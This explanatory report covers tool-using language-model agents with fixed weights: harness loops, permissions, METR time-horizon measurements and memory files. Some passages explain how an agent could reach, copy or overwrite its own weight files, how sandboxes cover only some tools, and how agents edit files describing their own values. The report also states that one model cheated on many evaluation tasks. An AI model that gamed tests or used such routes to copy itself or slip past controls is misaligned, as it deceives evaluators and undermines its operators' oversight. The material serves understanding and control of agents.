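# Language-model agents that use tools but cannot modify themselves: capabilities, risks and controls

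## How a model with fixed weights becomes an agent

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model then chooses again with the result added to its input. Programmers use such agents to repair code, and analysts use them to search the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more broadly, as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. In ordinary use of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, nothing the agent does changes the model's weights. They are the same for the hundredth action of a task as for the first, even though the hundredth may depend on everything the agent has found out by then.

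### The model by itself

A language model takes text and predicts how it continues. In an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*, software turns the words "the cat sat on the" into several whole numbers, called tokens, and the model computes which token is likely to come next (almost certainly "mat"). The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, building a long answer one token at a time.

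The probability of each token depends on the model's weights and architecture. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how the model responds to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of model weights, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. During training, developers run the model on many examples and adjust the weights slightly each time to make the outputs they want more likely. Running the finished model on new text, called inference, uses the weights but does not change them.

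Because its weights are fixed, a model keeps no record of its own past use. As Willison explains, each run starts from the same state, and a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because the software around it resends the whole conversation with every new message. All the text the model receives at one step is its context. The context window is the maximum combined length of that input and the model's output.

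A model alone can only produce text. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* illustrates the limits with two requests. If a user asks who the president is today, the model may give an answer that was right when its training data ended but is wrong now. If a user asks it to move the research papers in a downloads folder into another directory and rename them by date, it cannot do so because it has no access to the files.

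### Tool calls and the harness

A language model produces only text, but it can act through software that treats some of that text as requests. Suppose the context includes an instruction that the model can look up the weather by writing the function name `get_weather` with a city in brackets. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes `get_weather("San Francisco")`. A separate program finds that string in the output, runs the function, and adds the temperature to the context. The string is a tool call, which is text in a set format that requests an action from surrounding software. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The function's code may run on the user's computer or on the company's servers, as Anthropic's web search does, but in both cases it is separate from the model.

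A tool call is text, so a model can get its format wrong even when the action it describes is right. In July 2026 Willison relayed a report by the programmer Armin Ronacher that newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields to their calls to the editing tool of Pi, a third-party coding agent. The edits themselves were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to try again. No file changed until the model produced a call in the right format.

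The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the program that finds the model's tool calls, runs them and returns the results. It also supplies the opening instructions and keeps the records. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface that lets the model perceive and alter an environment; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model's obedience. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without the control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. The fourth condition is stricter than common usage. Willison uses "harness" for any software that gives a model callable tools, and notes that a simple one takes only a few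 dozen lines of code.

### The loop, step by step

One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request, and everything that has happened so far.
2. It sends the context to the model, which produces a piece of text.
3. If the text contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.
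4. If the text does contain a tool call, the harness runs it, or refuses to.
5. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and goes back to step 2.

Anthropic's *Agent loop* traces a short session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in the file `auth.ts`. In the table, "Bash" is the tool that runs commands.

| Turn | What the model emits | What the harness adds to the context |
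|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bash: run `npm test` | Test output with three failures |
| 2 | Read `auth.ts`; read `auth.test.ts` | The contents of both files |
| 3 | Edit `auth.ts`; then Bash: run `npm test` | Test output: all three pass |
| 4 | A message that the bug is fixed, with no tool call | Nothing further; the loop ends |

The weights are the same in every row, but the files on disk and the context change. The command `npm test` appears twice and gives different results because the agent changed a file in between. By turn 3, the context contains the failure messages and the source code, so an edit is a likely continuation, which it was not at turn 1.

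In symbols, write θ for the weights, cₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action the model emits, and oₜ for the result. Then

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ; θ)

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ

In the first line, π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability. The model draws aₜ from the probabilities that the weights θ produce for the context cₜ. The plus signs in the second line mean "append". The notation resembles that of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which made alternating reasoning and acting a standard design, and *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) still updates the context in this way. The most important detail is that θ has no subscript t, unlike the context, the action and the result, because the weights stay fixed. Behaviour changes from step to step because c changes, just as the function x² gives 4 when x is 2 and 9 when x is 3 without becoming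 a different function.

The formula describes real agents more closely with two refinements. First, much of a model's output is reasoning, such as a plan or a remark about an error. Yao and colleagues count this as an action that does not affect the outside world and so returns no result, though it is still added to the context and influences later output. Second, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request and could exhaust its context window, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. When the context passes a set threshold, Codex therefore replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. This step is called compaction, and it makes cₜ₊₁ a condensed version of cₜ rather than an extension of it.

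Anthropic warns that the summary produced by compaction may omit specific instructions from early in a session, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. If a user wrote "do not touch the database" at the start, the same model could be working hours later without that sentence in its context.

### How much the context can do, and what training adds

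Yao and colleagues turned PaLM-540B, a large Google model, into an agent without changing its weights, by putting one or two worked examples of reasoning and acting into its context. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than those of earlier systems on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Developers had trained those earlier systems by imitation and reinforcement learning on 1,000 to 100,000 task instances.

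Access to tools did not always improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the same model got 29.4% right by reasoning alone and 27.4% when it could also search Wikipedia. On the fact-checking test FEVER, it scored 56.3% without search and 60.9% with it. In a sample of HotpotQA failures examined by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of those with them. With tools, 47% of the failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

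These results are from 2022, and developers no longer rely on prompting alone. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first prompted frozen models to use tools, then began training tool use into the weights, at first with examples to imitate and later with rewards for success. The gains can be large. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, and its accuracy on a benchmark of difficult search questions rose from 29.7% to 55.4%. The researchers changed θ before the final test. "Fixed weights" means that the weights don't change while the agent works, even if the model was trained extensively for that work beforehand.

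The harness also affects performance, even when θ is held constant. Lambert reports an experiment by the chip company NVIDIA on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Before further training, the same model scored 3.8 in the Codex harness and 34.6 in the Qwen Code harness. Training in the Codex harness then raised its score there from 3.8 to 26.4. Lambert concludes that a benchmark score measures the model and harness together, and the ninefold difference between harnesses is hard to explain otherwise.

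### What "no self-modification" means

In the rest of this report, an agent does not modify itself if none of its actions changes the weights or architecture of the model that chooses its later actions.

An agent still counts as unable to modify itself if a company retrains or replaces its model between sessions, because the agent did not make the change. The agent may also write and run code that trains another model. That becomes self-modification only if the new model takes over choosing the agent's actions.

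There are four things an agent might conceivably alter about itself, and the definition excludes changes to two of them.

| What changes | Example | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent runs further training on its own model | Yes |
| Architecture | The agent adds a layer to its own model | Yes |
| Harness | The agent rewrites its standing instructions or the code that runs its tools | No |
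| Stored text | The agent saves a note that a later session loads into the context | No |

Self-modification here means a change to the model's weights, not to its notes or harness code. On a wider definition, in which the agent consists of a model and a harness, an agent that rewrites its harness has modified itself. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), a study of a model that controls a robot, defines the agent this way and counts the tools as part of the harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also treats behaviour as the joint product of model and scaffold, but assigns the tools to the environment. By contrast, de Macedo describes the harness as engineering around the model, "not modification of it". No experiment could settle which definition is right, but there is a practical reason to prefer the narrow one. Notes and harness code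 are text that a person can open, read and restore to an earlier version, and they influence the agent through its context or through what happens to its tool calls. A change to the weights affects every later output at once, and nobody can review it by reading the numbers.

Under this narrow definition, "no self-modification" guarantees less than it may seem to. Behaviour can still vary, as the two harness scores show, and the system can still learn. Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, describes a system in which θ never changes while a second, much smaller program learns from experience which of 729 possible context set-ups to give the model. In Paul's test, 60 tasks per run were too few for any clear improvement. Paul also lists systems that go further and search for better harness code or rewrite their own source. *SIA* (2026), a self-improving system, falls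 outside the definition because it updates its weights as well as its harness.

### Who can reach the weights

A model's weights are stored in files, which an agent could in principle read, copy or change. An agent reads a weight file by opening it through a tool call and getting some of its numbers back as text. (The inference software reads the weights constantly, but that is not an action of the agent.) Copying the file takes one ordinary command and no understanding of the contents, and it produces a second file with the same θ. Changing the file means storing different numbers in it, and the agent needs training software and suitable hardware if the change is to improve the model rather than damage it. Of the three operations, only changing the weights is self-modification, and it is complete only when the inference software loads the new version, because the agent's behaviour stays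 the same until then.

Whether an agent can do any of this depends mostly on where the weights are stored. Codex's command-line program runs on the user's computer, but as Bolin describes, it sends each context over the internet to an API, an interface on a server, and gets text back. In the usual set-up the weights stay with OpenAI, so the agent can't find or copy them by running commands on the user's machine. It would have to break into the company's systems to reach them.

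With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the file can be within reach. Bolin notes that users can point Codex at other servers that accept the same kind of request, and such a server may run on the user's own machine. The harness and its command-line tool stay as they were, but now the weights may lie in a folder that the tool can open. Some of these files are small: Willison gives 2.54 gigabytes for one of Google's Gemma 4 models, which runs on a phone, and 595 gigabytes for the much larger Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. An operator can keep even an open-weight model's files away from its agent, by running the model on a separate machine or blocking the folder. That protects the local file only. An agent with internet access could still download the public copy. (Whether agents can put copied weights to use is a separate question, taken up later.)

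An agent that calls its model through an API normally cannot modify itself because the weights are stored on machines it cannot access. For an open-weight agent with command-line access, the inability to modify itself is an assumption about the set-up, which holds as long as the agent lacks permission to overwrite the weights or the means to retrain them.

### Permissions

An agent's permissions, meaning the tools and accounts its operator has connected to it, determine what it can affect outside itself. A model with only a search tool can look up a company's address. If the same model, with the same weights θ, also has an email account, it can write to the company in the user's name. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can do anything the user could do from the command line, subject to rules about which actions need approval. It can undo its edits to files, but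 not its actions on remote databases or other outside services.

The harness and the surrounding systems enforce permissions, and the model receives information about them only as text. When a rule blocks a call, the harness adds a rejection to the context in place of a result, and Claude typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Codex also places a description of its restrictions in the context at the start, but a sandbox enforces them by limiting which files and network connections a command can use. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent whose commands can write to only one folder may therefore still be able to alter a company's customer records if someone has connected a database tool that allows it.

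## What tools let such a model do

A model without tools can work only from its weights and context. It does arithmetic by predicting digits, has no information about events after its training data ends, cannot click buttons on a screen, and follows one line of work at a time. Code execution, web search, screen control and delegation to other agents each remove one of these limits, but each has different failure modes.

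### Running code

When a language model multiplies two ten-digit numbers without tools, it produces the answer token by token, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A model that can run code can write a line of Python instead, and the harness runs it and returns the exact product as text. The model still has to choose the right calculation. Hu and colleagues describe two early designs, Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts, that became more precise at arithmetic and symbolic problems this way.

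Code execution also lets an agent check its work, as Claude Code did when it reran the tests after editing `auth.ts`. But this reveals only the problems the tests check for. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. They objected to poor code quality and broken project conventions, which tests rarely cover.

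### Searching the web

A search tool adds recent text to the context, so the model can answer from that text instead of from its weights. Hu and colleagues credit WebGPT, an early system, with showing that a model could browse the web to gather evidence for long answers. Looking things up also keeps other tools usable when online services change their interfaces. A model may write calls in a format that was correct when its training ended but has since changed, so Gorilla, another system in their survey, has the model consult current documentation when it writes the call.

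Search fails when the query is poor or the answer isn't there, which explains some of the HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues examined. An agent can also search when it has no need to. Hu and colleagues describe ReTool, which uses reinforcement learning to teach agents which questions call for a tool and which the model can answer from its weights. (A web page may also contain instructions meant to hijack the agent, which a later section covers.)

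### Operating a graphical computer

Many programs have no command line and offer no interface to other software. To use them, an agent needs a model that accepts images as well as text. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a tool call, such as a click at certain coordinates or text to type. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot. In principle, this lets the agent use any program that a person can operate with a mouse and keyboard.

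Agents often misread the screen. A command that opens a file returns its exact characters, but with a screenshot the model has to recognise them, and a click a few pixels off can hit the wrong button. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, mainly measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve gives an agent a 50% chance of success. In January, one of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two and a half to six minutes in visual computer use. The comparison covers models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

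### Delegating to other agents

A single agent has one context window and takes one step at a time. A harness can ease both limits by giving the model a tool that starts a second agent. The first agent writes an instruction, the second carries it out in a fresh context, and only the second agent's report returns to the first. Several such agents can run at once. They may all use the same weights, or one model may direct other, specialised models, as in HuggingGPT, an early system that Hu and colleagues describe.

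Delegation helps only if the work can be split. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is harder to split, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A second agent starts without that history and has to rediscover anything the first agent's instructions leave out.

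In the largest well-documented case, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company named it array-associated reverse transcriptases and compared its layout to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Because the agents' part was a database search that could easily be divided among them, the find is good evidence of how widely agents can search in a day but weak evidence of how long one agent can sustain a difficult chain of work.

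Scientists dispute who deserves the credit. Anthropic said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The CNN story *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quoted Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. By then, according to Bot Mutiny, the team had studied the enzymes for four years. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

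A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from a user's conversation. The Copenhagen work could therefore have reached the 950 agents only if Anthropic had trained a model on the conversation, or if somebody who knew of the work had steered the search or put the material into the agents' contexts. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), The New York Times reported Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If that is true, either people who knew of the work some other way guided the agents, or the overlap was a coincidence, which is plausible when two groups search similar DNA data for similar things. The agents' full instructions would help considerably in determining how much of the direction was human.

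### How errors compound

If every step of a long task has to succeed, the steps' probabilities of success multiply. When each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses the example of a 95% success rate per step, which gives a 36% chance of completing 20 steps.

This calculation assumes that every error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent detects and repairs a share r of its errors. Each step then fails for good with probability 0.01 × (1 − r), and

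P(all 100 steps end well) = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰

If the agent repairs half its errors, its chance of success rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%, the same as if it made one-tenth as many errors in the first place.

To repair an error, an agent first needs some sign that it made one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much such a sign helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models submit repeated answers to the same problem, and either told them whether each answer was correct or only acknowledged it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models faced without tools, resubmission raised the share solved by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the gains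 were 12.7 and 16.0 points. The difference is smaller there, perhaps because an agent that can run code already gets some feedback from running it.

Scoring was generous in both conditions, because an attempt counted as solved if any one of its submissions was right. The feedback also came from an answer key, which a user with a real problem doesn't have. When McFadyen and colleagues instead counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates on SWE-Bench Pro didn't change, because the models kept their correct answers.

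### The same model with a larger budget or another harness

Most tests stop an agent after a set number of tokens. Agents use tokens quickly because the harness resends the context at every step. For example, 100 calls with an average context of 50,000 tokens use five million tokens. An agent may therefore fail a test that it could have passed with a higher token limit.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger budgets than usual. They used the same simple harness throughout, which compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and ran five attempts at each task in each feedback condition. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one in the study. Where the budgets in published tests vary, it gives the upper end of the range.

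| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

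The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, so each extra problem solved adds about eight points. The gains in software are small because the published tests with larger token budgets already allow most of the extra tokens. Extra tokens do help a good deal in software. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the same line of work, reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens hardly help. AISI suggests that they help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent.

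AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task takes a person. On software and cybersecurity tasks, it follows a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which can greatly reduce measured ability. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the length of task at which the strongest models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in this length was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the smaller budget understated progress.

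In earlier work on cybersecurity, AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, dividing the tokens among several independent attempts, instead of using them all on one long attempt, worked best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks and worst where a new attempt had to redo work the agent had already done in its environment, such as partly repairing a program.

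Changing the harness can matter much less than NVIDIA's ninefold difference, described earlier, would suggest. When METR moved from Vivaria, the harness software it had built itself, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models in both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives the time horizons on the same tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
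| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different task scores in the two systems, and both did better in Vivaria. The most likely interpretation is that a harness has a large effect on scores when its format suits a model badly and a modest effect otherwise.

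### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to compare because 60% on one test may be easier to reach than 30% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced a common scale based on how long each task takes a person. A later version of its task suite, 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

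To set a human baseline, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8). Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing.

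METR then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. As METR gives it in a March 2026 analysis of the method, the probability of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An equivalent form is easier to use by hand:

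p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. To find the horizon for any success rate p, solve for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.6. For a one-hour task, the odds of success are 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, which is an 82% chance. The chance is 66% for a four-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task, so it falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 12 hours.

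A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long a person would take, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

### The published series

In METR's January figures, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached 60 minutes (32 to 106), and GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes (117 to 480). In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a fifth. The table gives corrected figures for later models, which Metavert copied from METR's data file.

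| Released | Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 min (21 to 105) |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 min (32 to 132) |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 min (27 to 170) |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 min (52 to 159) |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 min (24 to 109) |
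| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6 to 6.7) |

In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours (5 to 40) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider the figure robust, because the model cheated on many tasks. A later section discusses this cheating.

The newest measurements use a revised suite with much longer tasks, published for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. METR's estimate on the earlier suite was about 129 days (104 to 158) for models since 2023, so the pace is about the same or slightly faster.

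METR badly needed the longer tasks because the suite it had in May 2026 could not reliably measure above 16 hours, as it acknowledged that month in a notice on its results page. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and none took more than 30, so the curve had almost no data to fit above 16 hours. The lengths of the long tasks were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 hours might take five. The longest times on any such list are probably overestimates, because a task can get to the top by being long or by having an estimate that is too high.

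With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and found it very hard to tell models apart in that range.

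The rate at which METR's time horizons grow is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's rough correction for noisy task lengths lowers those of the strongest models by about 30%.

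Even a reliable doubling time doesn't show that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may explain some of the rapid growth in those years. It can't explain growth since then, because Fithian found that outside this range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length.

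### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

In the table above, the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. This ratio is 4^(1/β) in the formula, so it depends only on the slope, β. A slope of 1 gives a ratio of 4, and Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6 gives a ratio of 10.

Compounding errors explain some of the gap. If an agent had the same small chance of a fatal error for each minute a task would take a person, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. Its 50% horizon would then be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). The measured ratios are all larger, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors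 alone would give mixed results on most tasks. Much of the failure at a given length seems to come from particular tasks the agent can't do, and rerunning the same agent does little to help with those.

The curve-fitting also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The true gap is probably narrower than the published one, though still large.

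METR's designer notes that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to spot, need success rates above 98% before anyone would automate them. At a 99% success rate, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that estimate is unreliable because it depends entirely on the part of the curve that fits the data worst. Measuring the 99% horizon properly would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

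### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have results that a program can score. Most paid work isn't like that, and there are several reasons to expect agents to do worse at it than their horizons suggest.

METR compares agents with contractors who, like the agents, start each task without knowing the project. An employee who has worked on the same program for two years already knows where everything is and might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time. METR therefore advises treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

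Automatic scoring is another reason benchmarks can overstate agents' ability. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a colleague could maintain it, and the maintainers' rejections of passing changes show how much such a check can miss. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by algorithm, and that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its own suite. Developers can also train models on any task that a program can score. As METR's designer points out, models therefore get extensive practice on the kind of work that benchmarks contain, and a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises to avoid overstating the models' ability.

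Length is also only part of what makes a job hard. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices. A job's price ought to reflect the hours it takes, yet price did not correlate with the models' success rate, and METR's designer could not explain why. Long projects also usually involve other people, but no task in METR's suite required the agent to deal with a person over several exchanges.

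METR's November 2026 update added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links these weaker results to how models are trained. It reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

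## What an agent can change without changing its weights

An agent with fixed weights can still change its later behavior by changing the text or software around the model. It can also help train a different model. The table lists the main routes, from the mildest to those closest to self-modification.

| Route | What the agent stores | How it gets back into the loop | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
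| Learning in context | Examples, results, corrections | It is already in the context at every step | Until the session ends or compaction drops it |
| Memory files | Notes and summaries | The harness inserts them, or the agent opens them | Until someone edits or deletes them |
| Skills | Written procedures, sometimes with scripts | The harness loads one that seems to fit the task | Until someone edits or deletes them |
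| Own prompt or harness code | New instructions or software | The harness runs the new version | Until another version replaces it |
| Fine-tuning another model | A second set of weights | Only if someone puts the new model in charge of the agent | As long as someone keeps the weights |
| Research on a successor | Findings, code, training data | Not at all: it goes into a later model | As long as that model is in use |

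### Learning within a session

Researchers use the term in-context learning for when a model follows a pattern or correction that appears only in its context. Hu and colleagues describe an early version, Reflexion, in which the model writes a critique of its failed attempt and can reuse the critique in later ones.

Prompting can produce large gains. One or two worked examples were enough to turn PaLM-540B into an agent. But Hu and colleagues point out that this kind of prompting is slow and uses many tokens, and it becomes unreliable on complex tasks with many steps. The agent also loses what it learned when the session ends. If it works out how to run a company's tests on Monday, it has to work it out again on Tuesday unless it wrote the answer down.

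### Memory files, and an agent made of them

OpenClaw, an open-source harness, relies on written files more than most harnesses do. It connects a language model to messaging apps and gives it a folder of plain text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University group that runs several such agents, explains their purpose. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md sets out how it should behave, and MEMORY.md holds long-term knowledge. A separate folder contains a log for each day, and the agent periodically copies the important parts into MEMORY.md.

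OpenClaw puts AGENTS.md into the prompt at every turn. Following the instructions in that file, the agent starts by reading SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and the logs, so its identity and history are in the context after its first action. A timer also runs the agent about every half hour to check email or do maintenance, even if nobody has sent it a message.

The agent can edit all of these files, including the description of its own values. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave like different characters, and one agent can drift a long way from its original character through its own edits. (The files are also easy to copy to another machine, a scenario that *Personality Self-Replicators* raises and a later section takes up.)

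Some edits are useful. When browser software disappeared after a restart, Bau Lab's agents reinstalled it and wrote a start-up script to keep the problem from recurring. But this evidence is anecdotal and comes from a group that likes its agents. Its page includes no measurement of how much the files improve the agents' work.

### Saved procedures

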